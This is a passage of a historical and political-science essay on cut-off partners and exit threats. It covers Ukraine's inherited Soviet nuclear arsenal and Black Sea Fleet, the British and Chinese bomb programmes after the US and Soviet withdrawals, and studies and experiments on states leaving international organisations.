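The main base of the Black Sea Fleet was at Sevastopol in Crimea, which the Soviet government had transferred from Russia to Ukraine in 1954. The fleet's location therefore favoured Ukraine, but many of its officers were loyal to Moscow. In January 1992 Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Russian parliament's committee on international affairs, suggested in a letter that Russia should take over the whole fleet and then perhaps give Ukraine part of it. If Ukraine objected, he wrote, Russia could threaten to stop buying from Ukrainian arms factories and question the transfer of Crimea. Someone leaked the letter to a newspaper.

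Russia soon followed much of this advice. On 5 April Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, ordered the creation of a Ukrainian navy based on the fleet. Two days later the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, placed the entire fleet under Russian jurisdiction, and that night ships with crews loyal to Russia blockaded the base Ukraine had chosen as its naval headquarters. In May the Russian parliament declared the 1954 transfer illegal.

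Russia and Ukraine finally divided the Black Sea Fleet in 1997. Each was allotted half the ships, but Ukraine sold most of its share to Russia, which ended up with about 82 per cent of the fleet. Russia agreed to pay $526 million for the ships and about $98 million a year to rent its bases at Sevastopol for 20 years, mostly by cancelling Ukraine's gas debts. In 2010 Ukraine extended the lease to 2042 in return for cheaper gas. The rent depended on Russia recognising Ukraine's ownership of the port, and it ended when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and cancelled the agreements.

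Heavy bombers could fly away if their crews and host government allowed it. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) reports that Kazakhstan had sent all 40 of its bombers to Russia by June 1994. Ukraine kept its 44, including 19 Tu-160s, the most modern type. Russia had only five Tu-160s in late 1994.

Ukraine had little use for the strategic bombers it inherited from the Soviet Union once it gave up nuclear weapons, and it depended on Russian parts to keep them flying. In 1999 it agreed to give Russia eight Tu-160s, three Tu-95s and some 575 cruise missiles in exchange for the cancellation of $285 million of gas debt. It scrapped most of the other bombers with American money. Both countries gained from the sale, because Ukraine would otherwise have received only scrap value for the aircraft and Russia would have had to build new bombers at far greater cost.

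### Who controlled the warheads

Three republics besides Russia had strategic nuclear weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union dissolved. The table combines Sinovets and Budjeryn's figures for Ukraine with De Andreis and Calogero's for the other two.

| Republic | Long-range missiles | Warheads on them | Heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 130 SS-19s and 46 SS-24s | 1,240 | 44 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18s | 1,040 | 40 |
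| Belarus | 81 SS-25s | 81 | None |

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, including the bombers' weapons, and almost 2,900 tactical, or shorter-range, nuclear weapons. It had more warheads than Britain, France and China combined.

Tactical nuclear weapons were the first to leave Ukraine. Kravchuk halted their transfer to Russia in February 1992, complaining that Ukraine could not check whether Russia was destroying them. He and Yeltsin agreed in April that Ukrainian representatives would observe the destruction, and the last tactical weapons left in May. But Budjeryn found that Ukraine's defence ministry, still under strong Russian influence, had been able to resume the transfers without the consent of civilian leaders.

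Ukraine had better physical possession of the strategic warheads. Budjeryn's book said that Moscow still ran the three central warhead stores in Ukraine. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, disagreed. Ukrainian officials had told him in 1993 that their own personnel ran the stores, and retired Russian officers later confirmed it. Budjeryn accepted the correction after reading a Ukrainian missile commander's memoir, which says that the stores became part of Ukraine's armed forces in 1992, but she said this did not greatly change the reasons for giving up the weapons.

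Launch control stayed in Moscow. The CIS agreements required the Russian president to decide on any launch jointly with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and a special telephone line connected them. But missile crews needed codes from the central command to unlock their missiles, and only Russia could send those codes. The system also locked crews out after three incorrect entries.

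Kravchuk wanted at least a technical way to block a launch. In April 1992 the director of Khartron, a Ukrainian maker of missile guidance systems, confirmed that engineers could not add one without Russian consent. Kravchuk instead shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was supposed to refuse any launch order from Moscow unless Kravchuk gave him the code. The veto therefore depended entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty, and he did not swear allegiance to Ukraine until early 1994. De Andreis and Calogero mention that the Ukrainians could also have blocked a launch by parking a truck on top of the silo.

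Ukraine also relied on Russia to service the warheads and the SS-19 missiles, whose liquid fuel was toxic and corrosive. Kravchuk warned that Ukraine could become "a hostage of its own missiles". Russia relied on Ukraine's Pivdenmash plant for its SS-18s, so each side could have threatened to stop work on the other's weapons. But Russia had the stronger position, because it could eventually replace the SS-18s, while Ukraine had no plant that could make new warheads.

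### What Ukraine could have done

Sinovets and Budjeryn cite estimates that Ukraine could have gained launch control in 6 to 18 months. Time reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to break the codes in six months to a year. These officers had an incentive to give such warnings, which increased Western pressure on Ukraine. Sinovets and Budjeryn found reports of Ukrainian tampering hard to confirm. General Anatoliy Lopata, who led Ukraine's general staff, said nobody had asked the staff to prepare a plan for gaining launch control.

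None of the three types of weapon was ready for use against Russia.

| Weapon | Advantage for Ukraine | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| SS-19 | Ukrainian guidance system, and a range short enough to hit Moscow | Russian-made missile with toxic fuel, due to reach the end of its service life in 1998 |
| SS-24 | Ukrainian-made missile with safer solid fuel | Russian guidance system, and a minimum range of about 2,700 km |
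| Cruise missiles for bombers | Weaker locks, and probably in Ukrainian custody | No satellite data for choosing new targets |

European Russia, including Moscow, fell within the SS-24's minimum range, so the missile could not hit it. The American specialist Bruce Blair nevertheless thought that Ukraine could assemble a first deterrent at a relatively small direct cost. Maintaining it would have been harder. Ukraine mined uranium but could not enrich it or extract plutonium from used fuel, so it could not replace the warheads when they wore out.

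In 1993 Ukraine's space agency studied what it would take to build a new SS-24 guidance system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory. It judged all three possible, for about $3 billion. The foreign ministry separately estimated that once the existing warheads reached the end of their service life, in 5 to 10 years, reprocessing their material would cost $400 million to $500 million a year. Sinovets and Budjeryn point out that India, Pakistan and North Korea had started their nuclear programmes with less than Ukraine had.

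Ukraine therefore had a possible route to a nuclear force, but taking it would have been costly and dangerous. Ukraine's economy was shrinking fast, and about 30 per cent of its energy came from nuclear reactors whose fuel Russia supplied and could have cut off. The United States wanted Russia to be the only nuclear successor state. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, Budjeryn argues in her book that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to challenge under such diplomatic pressure.

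Sinovets and Budjeryn write that most Ukrainian leaders did not see the nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Kravchuk treated ownership as a claim to security guarantees and money. Yuriy Kostenko, who led the more assertive group in parliament, wanted to keep the SS-24s for the rest of their service life to gain time. The main advocate of deterrence, General Volodymyr Tolubko, wanted to operate the weapons jointly with Russia as protection against the United States. As late as 1994, a Russian deputy defence minister offered to leave the missiles in Ukraine under Russian launch control. Ukraine's foreign ministry opposed such arrangements because they would have required the close alliance with Moscow that the country was trying to avoid.

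### The bargain of 1994

In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament ratified the first START treaty with 13 conditions. It agreed to give up only 36 per cent of the missiles and 42 per cent of the warheads, and made full disarmament depend on security guarantees and compensation. The American and Russian governments refused to accept this as a valid ratification, but the conditions showed what Ukraine wanted in return for giving up the remaining weapons.

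The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed in Moscow on 14 January 1994 that Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia. In return, Ukraine would receive reactor fuel for the uranium in the warheads, which De Andreis and Calogero valued at about $1 billion, and American money to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers. Russia also reportedly cancelled some energy debt in exchange for the tactical weapons. In March the United States doubled its planned aid to $700 million, half for disarmament and half for economic reform.

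Ukraine insisted on receiving the fuel at the same pace as it gave up the warheads. This protected it against hold-up, because it could stop the warhead trains if the fuel stopped arriving. By late 1994 it had shipped about 360 warheads and received 100 tonnes of fuel.

Ukraine could not enforce the security promises by withholding warheads, because the promises would matter most after the last warhead had gone. On 5 December 1994 it joined the NPT, and Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect its borders and not to use force against it. American officials had deliberately offered "assurances" rather than guarantees, which would have obliged the United States to fight. The memorandum set no penalty for violations. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996, and Russia broke its promises by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the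 country in 2022.

### The case for keeping the weapons

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer (1993) had warned against the bargain before it was signed. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, he argued that only nuclear weapons could reliably deter a Russian attack, because Russia was about three times as powerful as Ukraine, Ukraine's army could not stop it, and no Western state would offer a meaningful guarantee.

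Mearsheimer also answered four objections. Some feared that other states would copy Ukraine. He replied that insecure states would want nuclear weapons anyway, and that a Russian reconquest of Ukraine would frighten Germany and Poland far more than a Ukrainian bomb. Others thought Ukraine too inexperienced to manage such weapons, but he pointed out that Ukrainians had helped to run the Soviet arsenal. He answered the concern about a preventive Russian attack by arguing that Russia could never be sure of destroying every warhead. He accepted that deterrence might fail disastrously and called relying on it a "Faustian bargain", but preferred it to a serious risk of conventional war between large powers.

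To show that Ukraine's force could survive, he imagined a surprise attack that destroyed every bomber and 90 per cent of the 176 missiles. Ukraine would still have 13 SS-19s and 5 SS-24s, carrying 128 warheads. If only a tenth of these got through, 13 would hit Russian cities. This calculation assumes that Ukraine could already launch its missiles. It also counts the SS-24s, which were unsuitable for nearby targets. Without them, 78 warheads would remain, which could still have been enough to deter Russia. But Ukraine would first have had to survive the months in which it was visibly trying to take control of the missiles.

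In *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, a reply to Mearsheimer in Foreign Affairs, Steven Miller of Harvard argued against keeping the weapons but acknowledged that the arguments for keeping them were not trivial. When an organisation gave both articles to members of Ukraine's parliament, they asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

Later critics have concentrated on what Ukraine would have lost by keeping its nuclear weapons. Pifer argues that it would have lost its partnership with the United States, its ties with NATO and Western support for low-interest loans at a time when its economy was collapsing. Budjeryn similarly argues that a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have been a different country in other respects too.

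Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal, contrary to Mearsheimer's prediction, but he was right to doubt that anyone would guarantee its safety. Budjeryn found little sign that Ukrainian leaders in the early 1990s expected a major Russian invasion. Pifer thinks the outcome might have been quite different if they had.

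## British and Chinese bomb programmes after their partners cut them off

Neither Britain in 1946 nor China in 1960 had a bomb when its partner stopped helping, but each tested one within about six years. Ukraine, by contrast, inherited nuclear warheads in 1991 but had no plant that could make new ones. British scientists had come home from American laboratories with little more than their memories. China kept its half-finished plants and the people Soviet specialists had trained, but lost the specialists and most of their documents.

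### What British scientists saw in America

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in bomb research. Two refugee physicists at Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, argued in March 1940 that a bomb was feasible, and a government committee agreed in July 1941. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, credits the committee's report with pushing Washington into serious action. American officials offered a joint project in August 1941, but the British did not reply. A year later Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should merge its project with the American one while it still had something to contribute.

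By then the US Army was taking over the American project and needed British help less. In December 1942 James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, argued for shutting Britain out of most of it. He reasoned that allies should share secrets only to help win the war, and that the British could not use knowledge about plants they were not building. He thought Canada might retaliate by withholding heavy water or uranium ore, but did not think this justified continued sharing. Britain had no strong threat of its own. Its officials studied an independent programme and concluded that it could not produce a bomb in time to affect the war in Europe.

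Churchill rescued the partnership by appealing to President Franklin Roosevelt. The Quebec Agreement, which they signed on 19 August 1943, promised a full exchange of research between people working on the same part of the problem. For large plants, it promised only whatever "ad hoc arrangements" would finish the bomb soonest. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, used this wording to limit what the British learned, as his biographer Robert Norris explained in a comment on Wellerstein's article. The British saw almost nothing of Hanford, the site in Washington State where reactors made plutonium. James Chadwick, who led the British mission, visited it once.

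Fakley, in *The British Mission*, counts 19 British scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Six of them led joint groups, and Los Alamos National Laboratory names Frisch as one of the leaders. The British worked on many parts of the weapon, but not in the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy. About 35 more joined a uranium enrichment team at Berkeley. Other British staff learned about reactors at a joint laboratory in Montreal, which partly made up for what they had missed at Hanford.

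### The McMahon Act and the decision to build alone

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue their cooperation after the war. Their agreement did not bind later presidents, and after Roosevelt's death American officials could not find their copy, which someone had misfiled among his naval aide's papers. President Harry Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, made a new promise to cooperate in November 1945. The following April, Truman told Attlee that the promise did not oblige the United States to help Britain build a nuclear plant.

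Congress then passed the McMahon Act in August 1946, which prohibited sharing nuclear information even with close allies. The case for secrecy had grown stronger that February, when British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union while working in Montreal. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days before. Britain had been excluded from the partnership, as China later was from Galileo when it lost its seat.

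The Americans knew the law might not stop Britain. According to *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay on a British government history blog, they considered Britain the country most likely to build a bomb next because its scientists were returning from the wartime Manhattan Project. Attlee told his foreign secretary in November 1946 that Britain should not give the Americans the impression "that we cannot get on without them". On 8 January 1947 he and a small group of ministers decided to develop a British bomb, although they knew the country could not really afford it. The ministers responsible for spending did not attend.

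### What the British remembered and what they had to redo

Under the agreement with the Americans, the British had left their written records at Los Alamos. They now compiled "a working manual" from memory, hoping to copy the Nagasaki bomb. According to *Knowing Machines*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, the most helpful contributor was Klaus Fuchs. He remembered the work unusually well because he had been spying for the Soviet Union, and unlike his colleagues, he had taken written material out of the laboratory.

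The former Los Alamos scientists could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about how to make it. Their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was "sketchy", unsurprisingly, since the Americans had kept them out of the groups that studied it. They had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still at Los Alamos, and their production workers had to invent and practise new techniques. The team had intended to copy the bomb, but the project's head, William Penney, changed the design in 1950 because of safety concerns and the team changed it again in 1951, so the weapon was partly new.

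In November 1944 the British hoped to avoid much of the work of developing reactors and weapons, and planned a post-war research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

Britain tested its bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after the ministers' decision. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years. MacKenzie attributes part of the difference to Britain's smaller budget for making plutonium, and part to the reluctance of other government bodies to release skilled staff.

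The knowledge that scientists brought back from Los Alamos may have saved Britain a year or two, but the time saved is hard to estimate, and the weapons team still had to do most of the work. Even a team that remembered everything would have had to wait for plutonium, and Britain's first two production reactors, at Windscale in north-west England, did not start until October 1950 and June 1951. The weapons team was still solving serious problems in the last year before the test. Without any experience from Los Alamos, it would probably have finished well after the plutonium was ready.

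Fakley writes that the British programme would have been "very different" without the wartime collaboration. He was a defence ministry official, and Penney edited his text, so his account may be generous to the British scientists. But he also reports Groves's view that the United States could have managed without them.

### How Britain regained access

Attlee's government had hoped a British bomb would help revive cooperation, but the 1952 test did not restore it. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb a month later, which left Britain behind again. Britain had only 14 atomic bombs in 1956, and the next year the two governments set up a project to supply American bombs to the Royal Air Force. These weapons increased Britain's firepower but did not give it the knowledge to design its own.

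Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design in November 1957. In 1958 the US Congress amended its atomic energy law, and Britain and the United States signed an agreement to share weapons information. The amended law allowed the United States to share design information only with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, and at the time only Britain qualified. According to Fakley, when the two countries compared their work, they found their weapons technology had developed in "remarkably similar" ways.

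By 1958 the American refusal to share information no longer prevented Britain from building any major type of weapon, and only made both countries pay for the same research. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made the United States more anxious to pool scientific work with its allies, so the British tests were probably not the only reason it resumed sharing. After cooperation resumed, Britain gave up some of the independence it had just proved, and from the 1960s it relied on American missiles to carry its submarine-launched warheads.

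### What the Soviet Union promised China

China's nuclear programme began with Soviet help. In October 1954 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered Mao Zedong a small research reactor but no help with weapons. Mao had a weapons programme in mind when he accepted this civilian help. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to argue that Khrushchev agreed to help mainly because he needed Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin.

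Khrushchev needed that support again in 1957, after rivals in his own party tried to remove him. On 15 October the Soviet Union signed an agreement to help China build a complete atomic industry. It promised to supply equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints. A further agreement in 1958 set 1959 or 1960 as the completion date for each project.

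Soviet weapons scientists led by Evgeny Negin arrived in Beijing in June 1958 to explain how a bomb works, according to the Nuclear Museum. Moscow allowed each specialist to discuss only his own part of a 1951 design and refused a proposal to share a more advanced one. The Chinese later remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak", MacKenzie reports. Soviet scientists were more open about reactors and basic physics, and Chinese physicists who worked at a joint institute near Moscow praised its free discussions.

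### The missing model and the recall of 1960

In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government in Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev feared that Mao would draw him into a war with the United States. He was also angry that China had delayed handing over an unexploded American missile and then delivered it with a crucial part missing.

The Soviet Union delayed the teaching model before suspending its delivery. Soviet officials first asked China to build a special storeroom for it, then said the storeroom was not secure enough. The model and its documents sat for months in guarded railway wagons. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership approved a letter suspending delivery for two years, on the grounds that sending the model could upset talks with the West on banning nuclear tests. According to the letter, the delay would do little harm because China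 would need at least two years to produce the material for a bomb.

All the Soviet nuclear specialists had left China by 23 August 1960, taking important blueprints with them, but some left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues. MacKenzie reports that two weapons designers left shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and use.

The Soviet Union had promised to help with 30 nuclear industry projects. Shen and Xia's figures show how far these had got by September 1960:

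| Stage of the 30 promised projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Fully complete | 9 |
| Engineering design complete or nearly so | 16 |
| Equipment supply complete or nearly so | 13 |
| Shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials | 9 |

These categories overlap, since a project could have a finished design but no equipment. Chinese engineers often had to start again because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

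China nevertheless kept a working research reactor, its uranium mines, a partly equipped enrichment plant at Lanzhou and its trained staff. About 260 Chinese had received Soviet training in nuclear engineering and design, and many more had studied physics or worked beside Soviet specialists. A former head of China's main nuclear research institute told Shen that its staff of nuclear physicists had grown from about 60 to 6,000 between 1957 and 1959. The larger figure probably includes technicians and other workers.

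China tested its first bomb at Lop Nur, in its far west, on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the last Soviet specialists left. The test came well within the eight years that Premier Zhou Enlai had allowed in July 1959. Shen and Xia conclude that the recall slowed the programme but may have strengthened Mao's determination to finish it. They also think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet aid.

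If China would have had enough bomb material by mid-1961 without the Soviet cutoff, the earliest date implied by the Soviet letter, then the cutoff delayed it by about two and a half years, since Lanzhou produced its first suitable uranium in January 1964. The cutoff may have caused less delay than this, because the Soviet estimate was a minimum and the famine and industrial disruption that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward would have slowed the work anyway.

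The Soviet Union lost its influence over China's nuclear policy. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* reports that in 1957 China supported a Soviet proposal to suspend nuclear tests, but in 1960, after the aid had stopped, it disputed a similar one. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the model a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and left Moscow without leverage.

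### How much weapons knowledge depends on people

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which designers pass on in person. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would partly "uninvent" the bomb. A country that wanted one later would have to repeat much of the original work, even if it had the old documents.

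The sociologists' first evidence comes from Los Alamos, where physicists had expected designing a bomb to be easy once they had the plutonium or uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Later weapons designers told the sociologists that computer models were not enough and that good judgement came from years of working with experienced colleagues. Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them an interest in saying so, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of such judgement.

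The history of later programmes is the most direct evidence about partners that were cut off. The table uses MacKenzie's approximate start date for each effort.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | Significant contact with an earlier weapons team | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None existed | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | 1957 |
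| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | 1968 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | No | 1967 |

Every later country took longer than the United States to reach its first test, although each already knew that a bomb was possible. The Soviet team even had a detailed description of the American weapon from Fuchs, but its scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, said his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. American officials alleged that Pakistan later received a tested Chinese design and still took several years to master it.

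The same table also supports the main objection. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without much personal contact with an earlier weapons team, and the Soviet Union and France were at least as quick as Britain. MacKenzie adds that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked. Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, could draw on far more American experience than any foreign programme could, but its first two tests failed in 1953. It had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs, so its failures also show the risk of trying something new.

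Another challenge comes from the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964. Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) tells their story. They produced a credible design on paper, but they did not have to make the fissile material, run a factory or build the weapon, and those tasks caused much of the trouble in the British and Chinese programmes.

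MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people can regain tacit knowledge without a teacher by doing the work themselves. Their evidence therefore supports a modest version of the argument, that experienced people save a new programme some time but a determined state can manage without them. They also concede that the dates in the table cannot show how long design alone took, because every country listed had to produce its own bomb material at the same time.

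### What slowed each programme down

The time needed to produce fissile material probably determined how soon each country could test a bomb. Britain tested its bomb two years after its first production reactor started, and China tested its own only nine months after Lanzhou produced suitable uranium. Britain had to build its reactors without having seen Hanford properly. The Soviet installers left Lanzhou before the plant was complete, so China had to finish it without them. The half-built plant was probably more useful to China than the teaching model of a bomb would have been, because China could finish the plant and use it to enrich uranium.

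British experience helped most in the weapons work, although it had large gaps where the Americans had restricted access. China had fewer people with relevant experience and compensated with a much larger effort. MacKenzie estimates that several hundred thousand people took part, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to look for uranium.

Both countries also benefited from knowing that a bomb would work, which neither the McMahon Act nor the Soviet recall could undo. The Americans had spent heavily on several methods at once because they could not tell which would succeed. In 1945 they published a general account of the project, so later programmes could concentrate on one method. Britain's success then encouraged France, where many had believed that only a superpower could build a bomb.

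## What studies of many withdrawals and bargaining experiments find

Historians write about the European fighter or the Soviet arsenal partly because the quarrels were dramatic. Partnerships in which a minister complained without consequence get far less attention, so famous cases cannot show how often states carry out their threats. Political scientists have counted departures from international organisations of every kind, and economists have tested how people bargain when one of them can walk away. Both sets of results need some adjustment before they can be applied to joint programmes.

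### How often states leave

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have compiled the largest dataset, which covers 198 countries and 534 organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (2026) reports 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. Of these, 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year. The other 101 were suspensions, in which the remaining members removed a country, usually for a time.

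Leaving is therefore rare. The two researchers write on the political science website Good Authority that 127 countries have withdrawn from at least one organisation, but only 90 of the 534 organisations have had a member withdraw. In a typical year, about 2 per cent of countries withdrew from an organisation. The rate had not risen in the 10 to 15 years before 2022, despite Brexit and the American departures under President Trump.

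Threats are much more common than withdrawals. The 2026 brief says that "by some calculations" states do not carry out about 90 per cent of them. Vabulas put the figure at 80 per cent in an interview with Khan (2025), *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*. That would mean one threat in five ends in departure, rather than about one in ten, which is a large difference for a government deciding whether to prepare for a partner's exit.

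Threats are difficult to count partly because it is hard to decide what qualifies as one. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court. Vabulas told Khan that she would still class this as a threat, because the one-year waiting period had not ended and the court said it had received no formal notice. The 2026 brief, by contrast, mentions threats and announcements separately. Counting angry speeches together with formal notices will make the notices look less serious than they are.

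Some evidence suggests that states usually withdraw once they have formally announced that they will. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) write in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations* that states announced their withdrawal over 400 times between 1913 and 2022. If that count is comparable with the 387 completed withdrawals, most announcements took effect. The comparison is rough because the paper may use "announced" loosely.

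A second team, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025), counted more than 120 withdrawal threats and more than 50 exits since 1945 in regional organisations such as the European Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Tverskoi gives the sample as 73 organisations.

| | Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | Panke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 534, worldwide and regional | 73, regional only |
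| Years | 1914–2022 | 1945–2022 |
| Departures | 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions | More than 50 exits |
| Threats | 80 to 90 per cent not carried out | More than 120 |

States probably carried out less than about 40 per cent of the 120 threats. The share would be about 40 per cent if each of the 50 exits had followed a separate threat, but some states leave without threatening first. Either of Vabulas's estimates is compatible with this.

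### What the counts miss

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found exits mainly by searching news reports, and added evidence from the organisations' archives and staff. The 2026 brief names the news database as Factiva, while their *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) names Lexis Nexis. News searches suit exits because leaving a treaty organisation is a public act with a date, and newspapers tend to report it.

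Counts based on public statements would suit threats less well. If a minister privately threatens to leave and the partners quickly give way, the threat may never be reported. The missed cases may well include some of the most successful threats. The counts will also include speeches that politicians make for voters at home, many of which were never serious. They could therefore overstate how often threats are empty. They could also understate it, if diplomats make many private threats that everyone ignores.

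Even a perfect count of unfulfilled threats would not show how many worked, because some states stay after getting what they wanted and others stay because they were bluffing. Vabulas mentions other reasons, such as a change of government or an obstacle in domestic law. Kenya threatened to leave the International Criminal Court and is still a member, though a hostile one.

### What threats and departures achieve

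The 2026 brief gives examples of successful threats but no success rate. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. The United States then negotiated lower costs and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. When the International Whaling Commission adjusted its whaling policies in 1959, Britain and Japan dropped their threats to leave, but the Netherlands left anyway.

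The brief also credits Trump's 2018 threat to leave NATO with making European defence spending rise faster. That example is less clear, because the allies had already agreed on the spending target in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. The postal case is better evidence, since the United States had a specific complaint, gave notice and stayed after it won new terms.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that states mostly use exit to negotiate. They classify two thirds of withdrawals as attempts to obtain change, but add that departure alone rarely brings deep reform. Motives are hard to establish because a government that only wants to escape an obligation can also claim to want reform. Vabulas acknowledged to Khan that states that actually leave the criminal court are often trying to avoid being held to account.

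A country is more likely to withdraw when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, which the researchers measure mainly by its votes at the United Nations. It then has more to complain about and fewer allies to help it win a vote. Withdrawal is also more likely when a country's power is declining. A state that expects to be weaker in ten years has reason to press its demands now, while a rising one can wait for better terms. Populist and nationalist governments complain more about international organisations but have not left them at a higher rate.

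Researchers disagree about whether organisations with greater authority have more withdrawals. The 2024 article cites one study that found they do and another that found no relationship. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, who studied over 120 threats, also wrote a book on what prompts them. According to the publisher's description, the causes include members' inability to exert influence and repeated defeats in majority votes. In their article, the researchers used case studies to examine what happens after a threat. They found that the outcome depends on the pressure the threat creates, outside events and the balance of power among the members. Organisations that changed often came out stronger.

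About half the states that withdraw later rejoin the same organisation. The United States left UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, at the end of 1984, returned in 2003, left again at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Almost 80 per cent of suspended countries return. Countries with more economic power, more oil or alliances with regional powers are less likely to be suspended.

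Leaving an international organisation can harm a state even if it intends to return. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, found that withdrawal is associated with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. Other states also become less likely to sign treaties with the leaver or elect it to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The average material loss from leaving economic organisations was small, however, which they attribute partly to selection, since states leave when they expect to lose little. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a country that depends heavily on its partners would lose.

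The organisations themselves usually survive. The 2024 article covers 532 of them from 1909 onwards and estimates how the risk of closure changed after members left. An organisation counted as closed if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its headquarters. Withdrawals in general had no clear effect, even when several states left, but the departure of founding members raised the risk. The exit of economically powerful states was associated with survival, apparently because the remaining members carried out reforms or worked more closely together, or because the state that had left came back.

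The general result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers took the lack of a statistically significant effect as support for their view that withdrawals do not endanger organisations, but it can also mean that the data contain too few comparable cases to detect a moderate effect.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments can vary a bargainer's alternative to a deal while holding everything else constant, which no study of real governments can do. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, 1989) tested the two rules introduced at the start. People in pairs took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that shrank with delay, and one person in each pair could leave and take a payment elsewhere.

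The two rules' predictions differ most clearly when one party could get a sizeable payment by leaving, but less than half the total. Nash's rule, with outside options used as the fallbacks, then gives that party more than half, while the rival rule predicts an equal split. The rival rule predicted the experimental results better. An outside option affected the deal mainly when the party holding it would otherwise have done better to leave.

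This supports the sceptical view of half-finished national prototypes, but people also choose an equal split when they want to be fair, so the results with a modest alternative could reflect either fairness or strategy. Cases with a large alternative are more informative, because a bargainer who can get 60 elsewhere will refuse an equal split of 100, however fair it looks.

Later experiments fit the theory less well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied four things in combination: the cost of delay, the outside option, the chance that talks would end suddenly, and who moved first. The results largely contradicted the exact predictions, and bargainers often wasted part of the available money. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour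 tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference. The models are more useful for judging the direction in which a better outside option shifts a deal than for predicting its terms.

The weaker side's stubbornness may matter most for a joint programme. A government with a strong national design may expect a partner with no good alternative to accept a poor share, and may lose the deal when the partner refuses.

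In an experiment by Morita and Servátka (2014), a seller could invest in an outside option, an alternative to trading with the buyer, before the two bargained. Standard theory predicts that a self-interested seller gains by investing. Morita and Servátka suspected that the buyer would see the investment as opportunistic and become less generous, and their results broadly supported this.

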